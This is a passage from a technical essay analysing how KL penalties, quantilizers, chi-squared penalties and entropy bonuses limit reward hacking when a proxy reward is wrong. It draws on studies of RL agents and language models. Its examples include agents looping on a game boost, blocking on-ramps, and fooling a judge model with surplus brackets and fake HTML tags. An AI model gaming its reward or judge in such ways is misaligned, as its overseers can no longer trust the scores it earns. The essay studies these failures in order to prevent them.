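| 100 | almost 1 | 86 | 81 |

An overestimate of 5 puts the true reward outside the robust set but does little damage, because the penalty keeps the exploit rare. With an overestimate of 20, the agent almost always uses the exploit, and with 100, the damage is close to the full overestimate.

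The change comes when the exploit's extra proxy reward reaches alpha log(1/q), which is 13.8 here. Always taking the exploit incurs a KL penalty of that size, so the agent prefers the exploit once the extra reward exceeds it. If the exploit is truly worse than the alternatives, the overestimate must also make up the difference. For example, if the exploit is worth 3 less than everything else, the proxy would have to overestimate it by 16.8 before the agent took it half the time.

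Above the threshold, the error term is close to Delta − alpha log(1/q), so each further unit of overestimate lowers the guaranteed reward by about one unit. Making the exploit rarer raises the threshold only slowly. At alpha = 1, a thousandfold reduction in q adds just 6.9. The temperature has a stronger effect. At alpha = 0.2 the threshold is 2.8, and even the overestimate of 5 lowers the guarantee by 2.2. At alpha = 10 the threshold is 138, and the overestimate of 100 lowers the guarantee by 0.22, but the penalty for adopting any good behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows is also ten times as large as at alpha = 1.

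### Exploits that take several exact actions

Many exploits require a sequence of actions. If the reference policy picks evenly among n actions and the exploit needs k exact ones in a row, then q is 1/n^k, and the threshold is

alpha k log n.

In a deterministic environment with ten actions, a sequence of six exact actions has a probability of one in a million and the same threshold as before, 13.8 at alpha = 1. A sequence of fifty exact actions raises the threshold to 115. The threshold depends on how precise the agent has to be. If half of the actions would work at each of the 50 steps, it is 35.

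This protection assumes that the exploit gives its reward only once. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes an agent in the racing game CoastRunners that kept circling to hit the same boost and never finished the race. Suppose such a loop takes 50 exact actions to enter and one exact action per step to continue, with ten actions available and alpha = 1. Each step in the loop then incurs a penalty of 2.30. If the proxy overrates each step by 2, the loop never becomes attractive. If it overrates each step by 3, the agent gains 0.70 per step and makes up the penalty for entering after about 165 steps, so the loop dominates only in long episodes.

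### What a designer has to know

To use the bound, a designer has to know the upper tail of the error under the reference policy, that is, how often that policy takes actions the proxy greatly overrates, and by how much. Underestimates by the proxy can only reduce the error term, and they matter in the comparison only if they affect pi'.

A designer can estimate the tail by sampling from the reference policy, but the sample may miss rare, large overestimates. If the designer examines 10,000 sampled actions and finds no overestimates, they can be 95% confident that the reference policy takes overrated actions less than three times in 10,000. At that rate, the error term at alpha = 1 is at most 0.04 if no overestimate can exceed 5, but it could be as high as 11.9 if overestimates can reach 20. A sample of this size would miss an exploit with a probability of one in a million 99% of the time.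 The designer would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it.

A small average error under the reference policy is no substitute. The exploit with an overestimate of 100 adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error, but it costs 86 in guaranteed reward. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue on related grounds that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent a language model from exploiting errors in a learned reward. They propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster when a policy favours actions that the reference policy rarely takes. Their analysis uses the *coverage coefficient*

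C = E_pi[ pi(a)/pi0(a) ].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average overestimate under pi is at most the square root of the product of the coverage coefficient C and the mean squared error under pi0. A policy that always takes the exploit has a KL divergence of only 13.8 but a coverage coefficient of one million. If the coefficient is limited to 1,000 and the mean squared error is 0.01, the average overestimate is at most 3.2. To apply this bound, the designer needs to know only the mean squared error, which can in principle be estimated from the reference policy's data, although a rare exploit makes this estimate unreliable too. Huang and colleagues aim to limit how far the trained policy falls short of any policy pi' by an amount that depends only on the coverage coefficient of pi', so that the trained policy is competitive with every policy the data cover well.

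Another option is to measure the error on the actions that the trained policy takes. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) bounds the loss in regularised value, judged by the true reward, by the policy's average of Delta² divided by alpha. This bound holds when the estimated reward is never below the true reward. It works well for small errors, but for the exploit overestimated by 20 it gives 399, when the actual loss is 13.8. The analysis also assumes that some reward function in the model's class is within a fixed distance of the true one for every action. If every function in the class overrated one exploit by 100, that distance would be at least 100, however rare the exploit.

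The choice of reference policy matters as much as the tail. An entropy bonus penalises departure from uniform random behaviour, which contains no information about which actions are safe. Suppose the household robot has 1,000 actions, of which washing the dishes and hiding them in the cupboard each have a proxy reward of 5 and the rest have a proxy reward of 0. With an entropy bonus at alpha = 1, the robot washes the dishes 11% of the time and hides them just as often. If the reference policy is instead the behaviour of a person who washes the dishes half the time and hides them once in a million occasions, then with the same proxy and temperature the robot washes them 99.3% of the time and hides them about twice in a million.

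The formula for the bound is the same in both cases, but in the second the reference policy gives the robot information that the proxy does not. With a uniform reference policy, a useful plan of 20 exact actions is as improbable as a harmful plan of the same length, so the penalty discourages both equally. The comparison with pi' = pi0 also becomes nearly worthless, because it only limits how much worse the agent can be than random behaviour.

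### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in a 2016 workshop paper, relies on a trusted distribution in a different way. It ranks actions by the proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction f of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take. With f = 1 it imitates that distribution, and as f approaches zero it picks the action with the highest proxy reward among those the distribution allows.

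No action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so the expected value of any nonnegative cost can rise by at most the same factor. According to MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, *New paper* (2015), the limit is 10 times for a quantilizer that uses the top 10% and 100 times for one that uses the top 1%. The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is or which actions cause it. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on costs achieves a higher expected utility.

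Carey restates the result for errors in a proxy reward. If the proxy is never too low and its average overestimate under the trusted distribution is at most b, then

true value ≥ expected proxy reward − b/f.

For the exploit with a probability of one in a million and an overestimate of 100, b is 0.0001. A quantilizer with f = 0.001 takes the exploit with a probability of at most one in a thousand, and its average overestimate is at most 0.1. Its KL divergence from the trusted distribution is at most 6.91 nats. A limit on KL divergence alone would protect much less, because a policy with a divergence of 6.91 nats could take the exploit about 55% of the time.

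| | KL-penalised policy | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer must limit | the average of exp(Delta/alpha) under pi0 | the average of Delta under pi0, with Delta never negative |
| Guaranteed true value | regularised value minus the error term | expected proxy reward minus b/f |
| Highest probability of an action | can approach 1 | pi0(a)/f |
| Exploit with an overestimate of 100 | almost certain at alpha = 1 | at most 0.1% at f = 0.001 |

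The quantilizer's cap applies to good actions too. If a brilliant solution has a probability of one in a million under the trusted distribution, the same quantilizer chooses it with probability at most one in a thousand, while a KL-penalised agent would choose it almost every time if its proxy reward were high enough. Neither method can distinguish a brilliant solution from an exploit when both have the same proxy reward and the same probability under the trusted distribution.

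Best-of-n sampling, a common method for language models, offers similar protection. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This raises the probability of any particular response by a factor of at most n, so the best of 1,000 responses is the exploit at most 0.1% of the time. Mroueh proves under fairly general conditions that the method's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.91 nats for n = 1,000, but this bound alone does not imply the n-fold limit on each response's probability.

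Quantilizers do worse than KL penalties when the proxy can also be too low. If it can underrate actions by up to c, Carey's guarantee falls by a further c(1 − f)/f, which is 999 for c = 1 and f = 0.001. This happens because underestimates can cancel overestimates in a plain average. A proxy that underrates 99.9% of the trusted behaviour by 1 and overrates the rest by 999 has an average error of zero, yet the quantilizer may choose only from the overrated part. The KL penalty's error term uses exp(Delta/alpha), which gives overestimates far more weight, so underestimates can't cancel them in this way.

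Carey shows that when overestimates and underestimates are both unbounded, only exact imitation of the trusted distribution keeps any guarantee. When only underestimates are unbounded, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure optimisation, never from a quantilizer in between.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks whose proxy rewards can be exploited. In one, a hopping robot earns proxy reward for leaning forward, although the true reward is for staying up and moving forward. In all three tasks, agents trained only on the proxy earned high proxy reward but low true reward, and quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents. The quantilizer with f = 0.01 was also clearly better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task that met the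 conditions of the theorem. The pinball quantilizers were neural networks trained on 380 recorded games, so they only approximated the policy that the theorem describes.

According to MIRI's announcement, quantilizers also perform poorly when ordinary actions in the trusted distribution tend to have very good or very bad consequences, and when the agent faces the same kind of decision repeatedly. An agent that picks from the top 10% of actions on each of ten days can make a particular sequence of choices up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. Choosing a ten-day plan from the top 10% of plans would limit the factor to ten, but the agent would have to rank whole plans in advance.

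## Proxy errors that the penalty does not contain

The bound on a policy's true value contains the error term alpha log E_pi0[exp(Delta/alpha)], which a single rare exploit can make large. Some errors make this term infinite, and others keep it finite but larger than anything the agent could gain. A penalty on actions can also be far too small when an exploit's reward comes from the states it leads to.

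### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxies whose errors are *heavy-tailed* under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of an overestimate above x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every t > 0. Power-law and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, unlike normal distributions. When the errors are heavy-tailed, the average of exp(Delta/alpha) is infinite at every temperature, so the bound guarantees nothing.

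Their first theorem shows that a different proof would not help, because the KL divergence itself fails to restrain the agent. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under pi0, some policies have an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To construct one, choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of all actions with a proxy reward above t to c/t. These actions alone then contribute at least c to the average. The divergence is roughly

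(c/t) log( c / (t · P(t)) ),

where P(t) is the probability of exceeding t under pi0. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

Suppose all actions have the same true value, and the overestimate exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. Under the reference policy, the overestimate has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The table shows the construction with c = 10. For comparison, the last column gives the largest possible gain, sigma · sqrt(2 KL), for a normally distributed error with the same standard deviation.

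| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t under pi0 | Probability under the new policy | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Largest gain with a normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 0.1 | 1.06 | 14.9 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.01 | 0.15 | 15.0 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001 | 0.02 | 15.0 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 15.0 | 0.02 |

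None of these policies gains any true reward. Even at a temperature of 1,000, the policy in the last row incurs a penalty of only 0.29 for its 15 units of proxy reward. The regularised objective has no maximum at any temperature, because the agent can always increase it by exploiting a rarer and larger overestimate.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result, because the policy in the last row behaves like the reference policy 99.999% of the time and so loses almost nothing unless the exploits are extraordinarily harmful. However, a higher proxy reward no longer indicates a higher true reward. Kwa and colleagues also point out that training need not end at such a policy. The proxy reward and the divergence may instead grow together, and the outcome then depends on the details of training.

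The theorem also applies to language models. Adding a word to a text has a deterministic outcome, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so one can build a policy that produces any chosen distribution over texts.

### When the tails are light

If the true reward is light-tailed, a small KL divergence from the reference policy keeps the average true reward close to that policy's. Kwa and colleagues also show that optimising the proxy works well if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. The optimal policy's true reward then grows without limit as the temperature falls.

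The optimal policy multiplies each action's probability by exp(r/alpha), where alpha is the temperature and the proxy r is the true reward plus the error. This exponential splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error. If the two are independent, the policy favours high true rewards exactly as much as it would if the proxy had no error. However, the error's tails must be somewhat thinner than the paper's definition of "light" requires. An exponentially distributed error with an average of 1 counts as light-tailed, but the average of exp(error/alpha) is infinite at any temperature of 1 or below.

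Independence is a demanding assumption, and a proxy that is right on average is no substitute. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error therefore averages zero at every level of true reward. But nearly all very high proxy scores come from the noisy middle range, so selecting for ever higher scores never raises the average true reward above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1.)

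### The tails of real reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is a *reward model*, a neural network that learns to predict which responses people prefer. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, whose distribution was ambiguous.

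Sampling gives little information about the extreme tail, so the paper also reports a search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and its probability under the chat model was about exp(−1,340). A policy that produces this sequence 1% of the time has a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gains only 0.019 in reward. (The paper prints 0.026, which does not match its own figures.) The sequence is far too improbable, and its reward too small, to produce the pattern in the theorem.

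The evidence is reassuring but indirect, because the researchers measured the reward rather than the error and searched only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Light tails also don't guarantee that the penalty contains the errors, because the errors probably depend on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that optimising against small reward models eventually lowers true performance. If those models were also light-tailed, the likely explanation is that the error depended on the true reward.

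### Bounded rewards

A bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, and the error term cannot exceed the largest overestimate. But the error term may still be far too large. Capping the overestimates in the power-law example at 1,000 gives an error term of 979 at alpha = 1.

Narrower limits don't necessarily help, because they also shrink the possible gain. Suppose a program grades answers from 0 to 1 and alpha is 0.01. If one answer in a million under the reference policy is worthless but gets full marks, the error term is 0.86. The guaranteed true value of a policy with perfect proxy scores is then at most 0.14.

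Clipping the reward can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Low average error is not enough

People who train a reward model usually check its average error on data like the training data. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows that if the mean squared error in such a check, measured under the reference policy, is at most a fraction e of the variance of the true reward, then the correlation between proxy and true reward is at least 1 − e.

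Optimizing a proxy reward can produce a very bad policy even when the proxy correlates highly with the true reward. Suppose the true reward has a variance of 1 and the proxy overestimates the reward of the earlier one-in-a-million exploit by 100. The correlation is still at least 0.99, but the policy with the highest proxy reward always takes the exploit.

A low enough mean squared error would rule out large overestimates, but the required level depends on the probability of the rarest action. If every action has a probability of at least q in the data, the square of any overestimate is at most the mean squared error divided by q. To guarantee that every overestimate is below 1 when q is one in a million, the mean squared error must be below 0.000001. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens. The rarest of these has a probability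 of at most about 10^-470, so no achievable test error is low enough to rule out large overestimates.

The problem remains under a KL penalty, although the numbers change. At alpha = 1, the one-in-a-million exploit adds only 0.00019 to the mean squared error at its threshold of 13.8. For a one-in-a-trillion exploit, the threshold is 27.6 and the contribution is less than one in a billion. However small the average error is, a rare enough exploit can contribute less than that and still take over the regularised policy.

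### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues use this kind of correlation to define reward hacking. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The correlation requirement excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and the comparison with the reference policy sets the threshold for failure.

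In a traffic simulator, for example, the true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, commutes get shorter as average speed rises. An agent that controls some of the cars and optimises average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Their main theorem is a lower bound on the true reward. Write mu and mu0 for the occupancy measures (shares of time per state and action) of the trained policy and the reference policy. Then

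true gain / sigma_true ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain / sigma_proxy − sqrt( (1 − r²) · chi²(mu || mu0) ) ].

The gains are average rewards per step relative to the reference policy, and the sigmas are standard deviations under the reference policy. Chi² is the average of mu/mu0 under mu, minus 1. The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. Maximising the bound amounts to maximising the proxy reward minus lambda · sqrt(chi²), where lambda = sigma_proxy · sqrt(1 − r²).

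This penalty handles a rare exploit much better than the KL penalty. Suppose the exploit with an overestimate of 100 is the only error, the error is uncorrelated with the true reward, and the exploit's true value is average. Lambda is then 0.1, and the square root of chi² for a policy that always takes the exploit is 1,000. The penalty is therefore 100, which cancels the overestimate, whereas the KL penalty at alpha = 1 is 13.8. The same cancellation happens for any single exploit, because making it rarer reduces lambda by the same factor as it increases sqrt(chi²).

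However, the designer has to know r. If a sample misses the exploit, the proxy seems perfect and the formula sets lambda to zero. The guaranteed gain is also modest when the correlation is weak. At r = 0.5, it is at most 0.27 · sqrt(chi²) standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some environments the guaranteed gain can never be positive, even though some policy improves both rewards.

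### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

The theorem compares occupancy measures, while the usual KL penalty compares action probabilities in each state. This difference matters when one unusual action has lasting consequences.

Suppose a robot chooses between two rooms at the start of an episode of 1,000 steps. The reference policy enters the second room 1% of the time. The proxy overrates every step there by 0.1, and the rooms are otherwise equally good. An agent that always enters the second room and then behaves exactly like the reference policy incurs a KL penalty of log 100, or 4.6 nats, once. It collects 100 units of false reward over the episode, so at alpha = 1 the penalty hardly matters.

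A penalty on the occupancy measure applies to the average step instead. The reference policy spends 1% of its time in the second room, so an agent that spends all its time there has a divergence of 4.6 nats and gains an extra proxy reward of only 0.1 per step. The agent therefore has little reason to favour the second room.

The earlier bound still holds in this example because its error term averages over whole episodes. But that term is 95.4, since the false reward accumulates over the episode while the penalty does not.

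Laidlaw and colleagues prove a general version of this failure. For any penalty that measures a standard divergence between action probabilities, on any increasing scale, they construct an environment in which some policy improves the regularised proxy but lowers the true reward. They choose the environment after fixing the penalty, so a designer who knows the environment might still find a scale that works.

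They also compared the penalties experimentally in the traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator whose proxy omits the political damage from lockdowns, a diabetes simulator whose proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, and a small grid world in which standing in a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered. In their RLHF task, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. The table gives median true rewards over five runs.

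| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | not separate | 6.86 |
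| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | not separate | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

In the glucose task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions but lets blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range. Penalties on actions alone brought no improvement. The chi-squared and KL penalties on states and actions achieved 86% and 81% of the improvement that comes from training on the true reward, so most of the benefit here came from comparing states. The choice of chi-squared over KL mattered more in the tomato task.

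These figures are for the best penalty weight in each case, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward. A designer would have to choose the weight without that knowledge.

For chat models, the KL divergence between action probabilities equals the divergence between occupancy measures, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two divergences to differ as language models become agents that use tools and hold long conversations.

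### Over-optimisation in language models

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested heavy-tailed rewards directly. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the scores of a small reward model and scored its responses with a stronger one. To create heavy tails, they raised the magnitude of each proxy score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. With a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose at first and then collapsed.

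Penalties based on higher-order Rényi divergences gave a steadier relationship between the two scores. These divergences, such as log(1 + chi²) at order 2, put more weight on actions that the reference policy rarely takes. For a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, they keep the average overestimate finite at any fixed divergence. The experiment shows that the theoretical failure can occur in training, but the researchers do not claim that ordinary reward models have heavy-tailed errors. The transformation may also have weakened the penalty, because a score of 3 becomes 6,561 when raised to the power of 8, while the penalty's weight stays at 1.

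Many developers have dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large training efforts from 2025 that succeeded without it, and argues that staying close to the reference model still means optimising the wrong objective. Dropping the penalty sets alpha to zero in the bound, so the error term becomes the largest overestimate of the reward anywhere the agent can reach.

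*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of reward for training the same model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One reward comes from a program that checks the answer, and the other from a small language model that is given the correct answer and grades from 1 to 5. The table gives the test accuracy of the model with 1.5 billion parameters.

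| Training | Reward from a program | Reward from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty made almost no difference when the program was the judge. When a language model was the judge, training without a penalty destroyed the trained model's ability to solve the problems. In a similar run, a smaller model fooled the judge with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The collapse occurred even though the reward was bounded and the judge's grades could be at most 4 points too high. Ackermann and colleagues propose a gradient penalty, which discourages policies whose reward changes sharply with small changes in the model's parameters. The bound does not cover this method, because the penalty does not measure distance from a reference policy.

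The direction of the errors matters too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that, in every replication run, training on an automatic checker that errs in the agent's favour led to lower true reward than training on exact rewards. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but policies trained on a reward model adjusted to err on the low side did not need the penalty. Both results fit the bound. If Delta is never positive, every policy's true value is at least its proxy value, whatever its distance from the reference policy.

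The bound does not predict how quickly a policy improves. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy currently produces.

### Stopping early or raising the temperature

Developers can limit the damage from these failures, whatever the error in the proxy, by stopping training before the policy has moved far. If the true reward is sub-Gaussian, the earlier limit on gains, sigma · sqrt(2 KL), also applies to losses. The loss is at most 0.2 sigma at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, and at most 1.41 sigma at 1 nat. But stopping early enough to rule out serious harm also rules out large improvements.

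A small divergence also does not mean that the agent has learned anything useful. In the power-law example, a policy can give a probability of 0.0004 to actions overrated by more than 100 million. Its divergence is then 0.019 nats, and its proxy reward rises by 60,000 while its true reward does not increase.

Ackermann and colleagues used early stopping in an instruction-following experiment. They measured how often a stronger language model preferred the trained model's response to a reference response.

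| Training, with early stopping | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |

Early stopping prevented a collapse, but without a penalty the two smaller models gained almost nothing. The researchers also chose when to stop by watching the win rate during training. A developer who sees only the proxy reward can't do this, because the proxy usually keeps rising after the true reward has peaked.

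The other reply is to raise the temperature, alpha. This works when the errors are bounded, but no temperature is high enough when they have uncapped heavy tails. With the power-law overestimates capped at 1,000, raising alpha from 1 to 100 reduces the error term from 979 to 1.51, close to the average overestimate. But the penalty for drawing from the best thousandth of the reference policy's behaviour is then 691 units of reward, so the agent would barely depart from the reference policy.

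In the pandemic and glucose simulators, Laidlaw and colleagues tried a wide range of weights for the penalties on actions, and none clearly improved on the reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty for a model that summarises Reddit posts. No fixed weight did as well as periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one, which raised the win rate from 62% to 78%. In theory, the optimal policy after several such resets is the same as with a single, weaker penalty, so the gain must have come from how training proceeded, which a bound on the optimal policy does not describe.

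## How action entropy changes the states an agent visits

The MaxEnt objective adds up entropy bonuses over a whole episode, so an agent can collect more of them by moving to states where acting randomly loses little reward. It may therefore take a different route from an agent trained on reward alone. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) find in *Viability of Future Actions* that this effect keeps agents away from danger, while Zhang and colleagues find that it can lead them into failure.

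### Counting acceptable actions

Suppose n of the actions in a state are equally good and the agent never takes any of the others. The soft value of the state is then

V = Q + alpha log n,

where Q is the value of taking any one of the good actions. A state with four safe actions is worth 1.386 alpha more than a state with one, even if both lead to the same reward.

At a fork between these two states, the agent picks the one with four safe actions 80% of the time at any temperature, because the odds equal the ratio of the numbers of safe actions, 4 to 1. Over several steps, these ratios multiply. For example, one path might follow a ledge with one safe action at each of five steps, while another crosses a field with four safe actions at each of five steps. The ledge then has one safe sequence of actions and the field has 4^5 = 1,024, so with equal rewards the agent crosses the field 99.9%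 of the time.

The temperature alpha affects how often the agent takes each path only when their rewards differ. If the ledge's reward is 3 higher than the field's, the agent takes the ledge 1.9% of the time at alpha = 1 and 99.97% of the time at alpha = 0.2. The two paths are equally likely at alpha = 0.43, where the field's entropy bonus of 6.93 alpha equals the ledge's extra reward of 3.

A KL penalty measured from the uniform policy has the same effect if the agent can't change the length of the episode. The penalty is 1.386 alpha per step on the ledge and zero in the field. If the agent can change the length, the two objectives differ, because with discrete actions an entropy bonus favors longer episodes and a KL penalty favors shorter ones.

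### Keeping away from the cliff

Massiani and colleagues study agents that must avoid a set of failure states. They call an action *viable* if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it. In a state with n viable actions, a safe policy has an entropy of at most log n, so states near failure, where fewer actions are viable, offer a smaller entropy bonus. This makes the states that lead to them less attractive too, and the effect weakens with distance.

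The main example is a grid in which the agent starts in the bottom left corner and loses 1 point per step until it reaches the right-hand column. Three cells in the middle of the bottom row form a cliff. The *fenced* version removes the moves that would take the agent over the edge, so a cell beside the cliff has three moves instead of four. At higher temperatures, the agent's most probable path runs further from the cliff and takes longer, even though the agent cannot fall.

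The gain from each step is small. If an agent chose evenly among its available moves, having four moves instead of three would increase its entropy bonus by 0.288 alpha. A detour that added one step but avoided three cells beside the cliff would therefore improve the agent's objective only above a temperature of about 1.2. At very high temperatures, the agent may not finish the task. When Massiani and colleagues removed the reward and kept only the entropy bonus, the most probable path from the left side led to the top left corner rather than the target.

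They also prove two results for finite problems with deterministic dynamics. The first is that raising the temperature never lowers the optimal policy's expected discounted total of entropy. They use this total as a measure of robustness because, they argue, it reflects how many viable actions the policy keeps available in the long run. The result is unsurprising, since a higher temperature puts more weight on entropy, and it doesn't establish that the policy withstands noise. They rely on experiments for that claim and leave a proof to future work.

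The second result replaces the restriction to viable actions with a penalty for failure, since a learning agent doesn't know in advance which actions are viable. A large enough penalty makes the probability of each unviable action arbitrarily small and brings the policy arbitrarily close to the restricted one. No finite penalty reduces that probability to zero, but a designer can deploy the policy's *mode*, which always takes the most probable action and is completely safe above some finite penalty.

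The penalty must rise with the temperature. Suppose a state has one safe action and three that incur a penalty of 10. The softmax agent takes an unsafe action 0.014% of the time at alpha = 1, but 52% of the time at alpha = 10. The penalty must also be larger when the failure comes long after the mistake, because the agent discounts later losses. With a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty for a crash that becomes unavoidable 50 steps in advance must be 13 times as large as the penalty for an immediate crash.

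### Noise in the commands

Massiani and colleagues trained SAC agents at fixed temperatures on two simulated machines without disturbances, then tested the mode of each policy with uniform random noise added to every command. The first is a pendulum that starts upright and fails at 90 degrees. It loses less reward the closer it leans to 40 degrees, but its motor is too weak to recover from that angle. The second is a one-legged hopping robot that should move forward without falling. The table gives the share of test episodes without a failure, averaged over 25 training runs. At a noise level of 2 for the pendulum or 1 for the hopper, the noise can be as large as the strongest command.

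| Temperature | Pendulum, noise 1 | Pendulum, noise 1.6 | Pendulum, noise 2 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise 0.5 | Hopper, noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 20% | 0% | 92% | 35% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

The effect is large, and the pendulum's behaviour fits the explanation. Agents trained at higher temperatures hold the pendulum closer to upright, where noise has to push it further before it falls, and they earn less reward by doing so. The test used only the mode of each policy, so the protection must come from the states the agent visits and how it responds there, not from random actions during the test.

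The hopper results vary more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at alpha = 1 and noise 0.5. Some agents trained at high temperatures learned to stand still. This counts as success in the table, which records only whether the robot failed, but it would not satisfy a designer who wanted the robot to go somewhere.

These tests cover only small, independent pushes at every step, not a motor that always pulls to one side, a blocked path or a wrong reward function. Massiani and colleagues ask whether the agent stays out of the failure states, and they distinguish this from Eysenbach and Levine's theorems, which concern how much reward the agent keeps. If robustness to noise matters, they advise against the common practice of gradually lowering the temperature during training.

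### When the good route is narrow

The formula V = Q + alpha log n applies even when all n actions are bad. If every action in a state leads to the same poor outcome, the agent can choose at random without giving up any reward, and it collects the full entropy bonus. Zhang and colleagues show how this bonus can mislead an agent one step earlier.

In their example, an action is a number between −1 and 1. At the start, any negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1, and all others cost 20. In the bad state, every action costs 1. An agent that maximises expected reward goes to the good state and acts precisely. At alpha = 1 and with a discount factor of 0.99, however, the soft value of heading for the good state is

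0.99 · log( 0.2 · e^1 + 1.8 · e^(−20) ) = −0.603,

while for the bad state it is

0.99 · log( 2 · e^(−1) ) = −0.304.

The MaxEnt objective therefore ranks the bad state higher. The exact softmax policy would still choose the good state 43% of the time. SAC does worse because it represents the policy as a single bell curve, whose centre settles among the actions that lead to the bad state. PPO, which Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, learned to choose the good state.

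The size of the loss depends on the temperature. Only a tenth of the actions work in the good state, so the bad state scores higher under the objective whenever its reward is less than alpha log 10 below the good state's. At alpha = 1 this margin is 2.30, which exceeds the actual difference of 2. At alpha = 0.2 the margin is only 0.46, and the softmax policy would choose the good state 99.9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that at any positive temperature, some reward for the bad state will mislead the agent. But at low temperatures that reward must be close to the good state's, so a single trap of this size reduces the agent's reward only slightly.

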